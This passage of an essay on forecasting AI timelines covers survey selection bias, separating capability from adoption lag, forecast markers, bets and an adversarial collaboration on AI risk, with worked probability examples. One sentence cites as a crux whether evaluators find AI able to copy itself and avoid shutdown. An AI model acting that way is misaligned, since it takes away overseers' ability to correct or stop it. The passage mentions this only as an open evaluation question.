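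Surveying everyone who received a job offer from a lab would be especially informative because it would include people who said no. Suppose a lab makes offers to 100 equally qualified people. The 60 who accept give AGI by 2030 a 50 per cent chance on average, and the 40 who decline give it 25 per cent. The average for all 100 is 40 per cent, so a poll of only the new staff would overstate it by ten points, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

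The researcher could ask both groups again a year later. Public news would affect both, so if only the people who joined the lab gave earlier dates than before, either inside information or their new colleagues had probably persuaded them. To tell which, she could ask what results had changed their minds, and compare staff who had used unreleased models with staff who hadn't. She would also need to include people who leave the lab, or the sample would slowly lose those who came to doubt the lab's mission.

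### Forecast the lag separately

A forecaster can make all of these corrections and still be asking a bad question. A date for when AI will "transform the economy" mixes capability with adoption, so it is better to forecast the capability and the delay before its economic effect separately, then combine them.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to do most office work will arrive in 2028 (40 per cent), in 2033 (30 per cent) or later (30 per cent). She expects a large economic effect either 3 years after that (25 per cent) or 10 years after (75 per cent), whenever the AI arrives. Her chance of having the capability by 2033 is then 70 per cent. For an economic effect by 2035, however, the AI would have to arrive in 2028 *and* the lag would have to be short:

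0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

Every other combination ends in 2036 or later. She can therefore be fairly confident about the technology and still think a large economic effect by 2035 is unlikely. The next table shows the results if she changes only her estimate of the lag.

| Assumed lag | Chance of a large economic effect by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 3 years (25%) or 10 years (75%) | 10% |
| 2 years (25%) or 10 years (75%) | 17.5% |
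| 3 years (75%) or 10 years (25%) | 30% |
| 3 years (25%) or 7 years (75%) | 40% |
| 2 years (25%) or 7 years (75%) | 47.5% |

Shortening the longer lag from ten years to seven quadruples the chance. If she instead kept her original lags and became certain that the capability would arrive in 2028, the chance would rise only to 25 per cent. She would therefore gain more from studying how firms adopt software than from previewing the next model. The jumps in the table are too abrupt because she considered only a few dates. Her forecast would change more smoothly if she spread the probability over every year.

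She also assumed that the lag is the same length whenever the capability arrives, which may be wrong. If the capability arrives early because AI is improving itself, the AI might also be unusually good at helping firms adopt it.

Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap". He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. He bases this median loosely on personal computers, which he says took about 20 years to spread to most jobs once they had become invaluable.

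Some of his readers treated the two forecasts as one anyway. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if he was right about 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered him a bet. Another reader multiplied the two probabilities and got 1/16, or about 6 per cent, for AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030. That is a much better reading, though it leaves out some possibilities, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year gap. It also assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If early AGI made a short gap twice as likely, the answer would be 12.5 per cent.

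In the same discussion, a technical lead at a software company wrote that the job had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months. An employee of a state agency replied that nothing had changed at the agency, whose IT department couldn't keep its existing software up to date. Both could be right, but if each generalised from their own office, they would probably give very different estimates of the lag.

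As an example of such a lag, Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. The 69-year gap may come mainly from asking about tasks in one question and jobs in the other.

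### Set dates, keep score and bet carefully

A forecaster who has corrected her estimate should decide in advance what would change it. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should reconsider longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Such markers need careful wording, as the second trigger shows. On Anthropic's index, described earlier, AI "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but did at least large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent. The trigger therefore went off at Anthropic some time ago if "substantially automate" means doing at least large parts of the task, but has not gone off if it means leading the work. A useful marker also specifies who will measure the result and on what date. Forecasters should include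 some markers that would move them towards *later* dates, such as AI agents still needing constant supervision in customer support at the end of 2028.

Publishing the markers makes them harder to revise. Lunt thought the *AI 2027* scenario was far off and looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that being right wouldn't count without a public prediction, and so wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

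Once markers have dates, other people can score them, but it takes many forecasts to learn much about anyone's skill. Suppose a forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time. A judge would need about 25 independent predictions to distinguish her from someone whose predictions come true half the time, because even with that many, chance would typically move the result by ten percentage points. Predictions about AI are rarely independent, because one strong model can settle several at once. The formula for correlated opinions also applies to questions. If the correlation between outcomes is only 0.1, 25 questions count as about seven independent ones, and no number of questions would count as more than ten. This is a good reason to score AI forecasters partly on other subjects, and to be cautious about the groups' past accuracy described earlier.

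Bets discourage people from exaggerating, but the terms have to match what they believe. The reader who wanted to bet with Alexander offered to pay him $3,000 if knowledge-work employment collapsed, and Alexander would pay $1,000 if it didn't. Those odds would be fair for an event with a 25 per cent chance. But Alexander had given that probability to a capability, and his probability for a collapse in jobs by the same date must be much lower, so refusing the bet would have shown nothing about his sincerity. Another reader asked what counted as knowledge work, what it meant to replace a worker and who would hold the money.

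Even with a well-defined bet on AGI, a $1,000 prize might be worth next to nothing in a world where AI had taken everyone's job, as one reader pointed out. The two sides can partly solve this if the sceptic pays immediately, while the money is still useful to the believer, and the believer repays a larger sum if AGI doesn't arrive on time. Market prices are another such check, with the weaknesses described earlier.

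### Work with someone who disagrees

People who disagree can also try to find out why. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study or investigate a question together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field.

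For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover.

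| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but that measure makes the groups look closer than they were. The sceptics' odds would have had to double more than eight times to match the worried group's at the start, and nearly eight times at the end. Many participants also did not attribute their changes to the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

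Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also agreed about much of the technology. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

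The best shared crux was whether an organisation such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Near-term economic effects were not a strong crux, so even excellent data on jobs and productivity might do little to settle this argument.

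A forecaster can borrow the method of testing cruxes for her own markers. In one of the institute's examples, a worried participant starts at 25 per cent and names an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 per cent. The two possibilities, weighted by their chances, must average to the starting estimate:

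0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

A forecaster contradicts herself if the changes she plans to make to her forecast, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, don't average to zero. A common mistake is to plan a large move towards short timelines if the next model is impressive, and no move if it isn't.

The participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute suspects this is mostly sensible, because peers they trust would probably have changed their minds in response to new evidence. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can miss evidence that each member would have found convincing alone.

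Such a small convergence is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in them described some change in beliefs, 24 per cent described none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The project on AI risk was also small, and its worried members came partly through the same networks whose echo effects a forecaster needs to correct for. A version about timelines could pair lab engineers with economists and draw both from defined lists. They might agree more quickly, because many of their disagreements concern the next few years rather than 2100.

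### When the correction goes too far

Even a forecaster who distrusts insiders' agreement would normally be mistaken to treat it as evidence that they are wrong. In the earlier calculation, counting ten colleagues as two lowered her estimate from 99 per cent to 31, which is still about three times her starting estimate of 10 per cent. If all ten had copied one person, her estimate would be 18 per cent, and if their agreement were worthless, it would be 10. She could justify going lower only if insiders were more likely to predict AGI when it wasn't coming than when it was, and neither selection nor copying would normally have that effect.

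She could also correct for the same thing twice. Shared sources, optimism and financial interests all make people's errors more alike, so a good estimate of ρ already includes much of their effect. If she counts ten opinions as only two, then halves that number because the people own shares in AI companies, she is probably discounting some of the same bias again.

Guesses about motives are especially unreliable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had assumed that people predicted AGI too early because they hoped to live to see it. After reading about Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which underestimated progress, the commenter concluded that its biases had worked in the opposite direction. The commenter had repeatedly found that adjusting for people's supposed motives, instead of looking at their statements and track records, was easy to justify but misleading.

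The correction must apply to outsiders as well. Suppose the forecaster also hears from ten economists who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030, and each doubt, if independent, would halve her odds. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.45, the ten count as two independent people. Two doublings and two halvings cancel out, and she stays at 10 per cent. If she discounted only the insiders, she would double her odds twice and halve them ten times, and the echo effect among the economists would lower her forecast to about 0.04 per cent.
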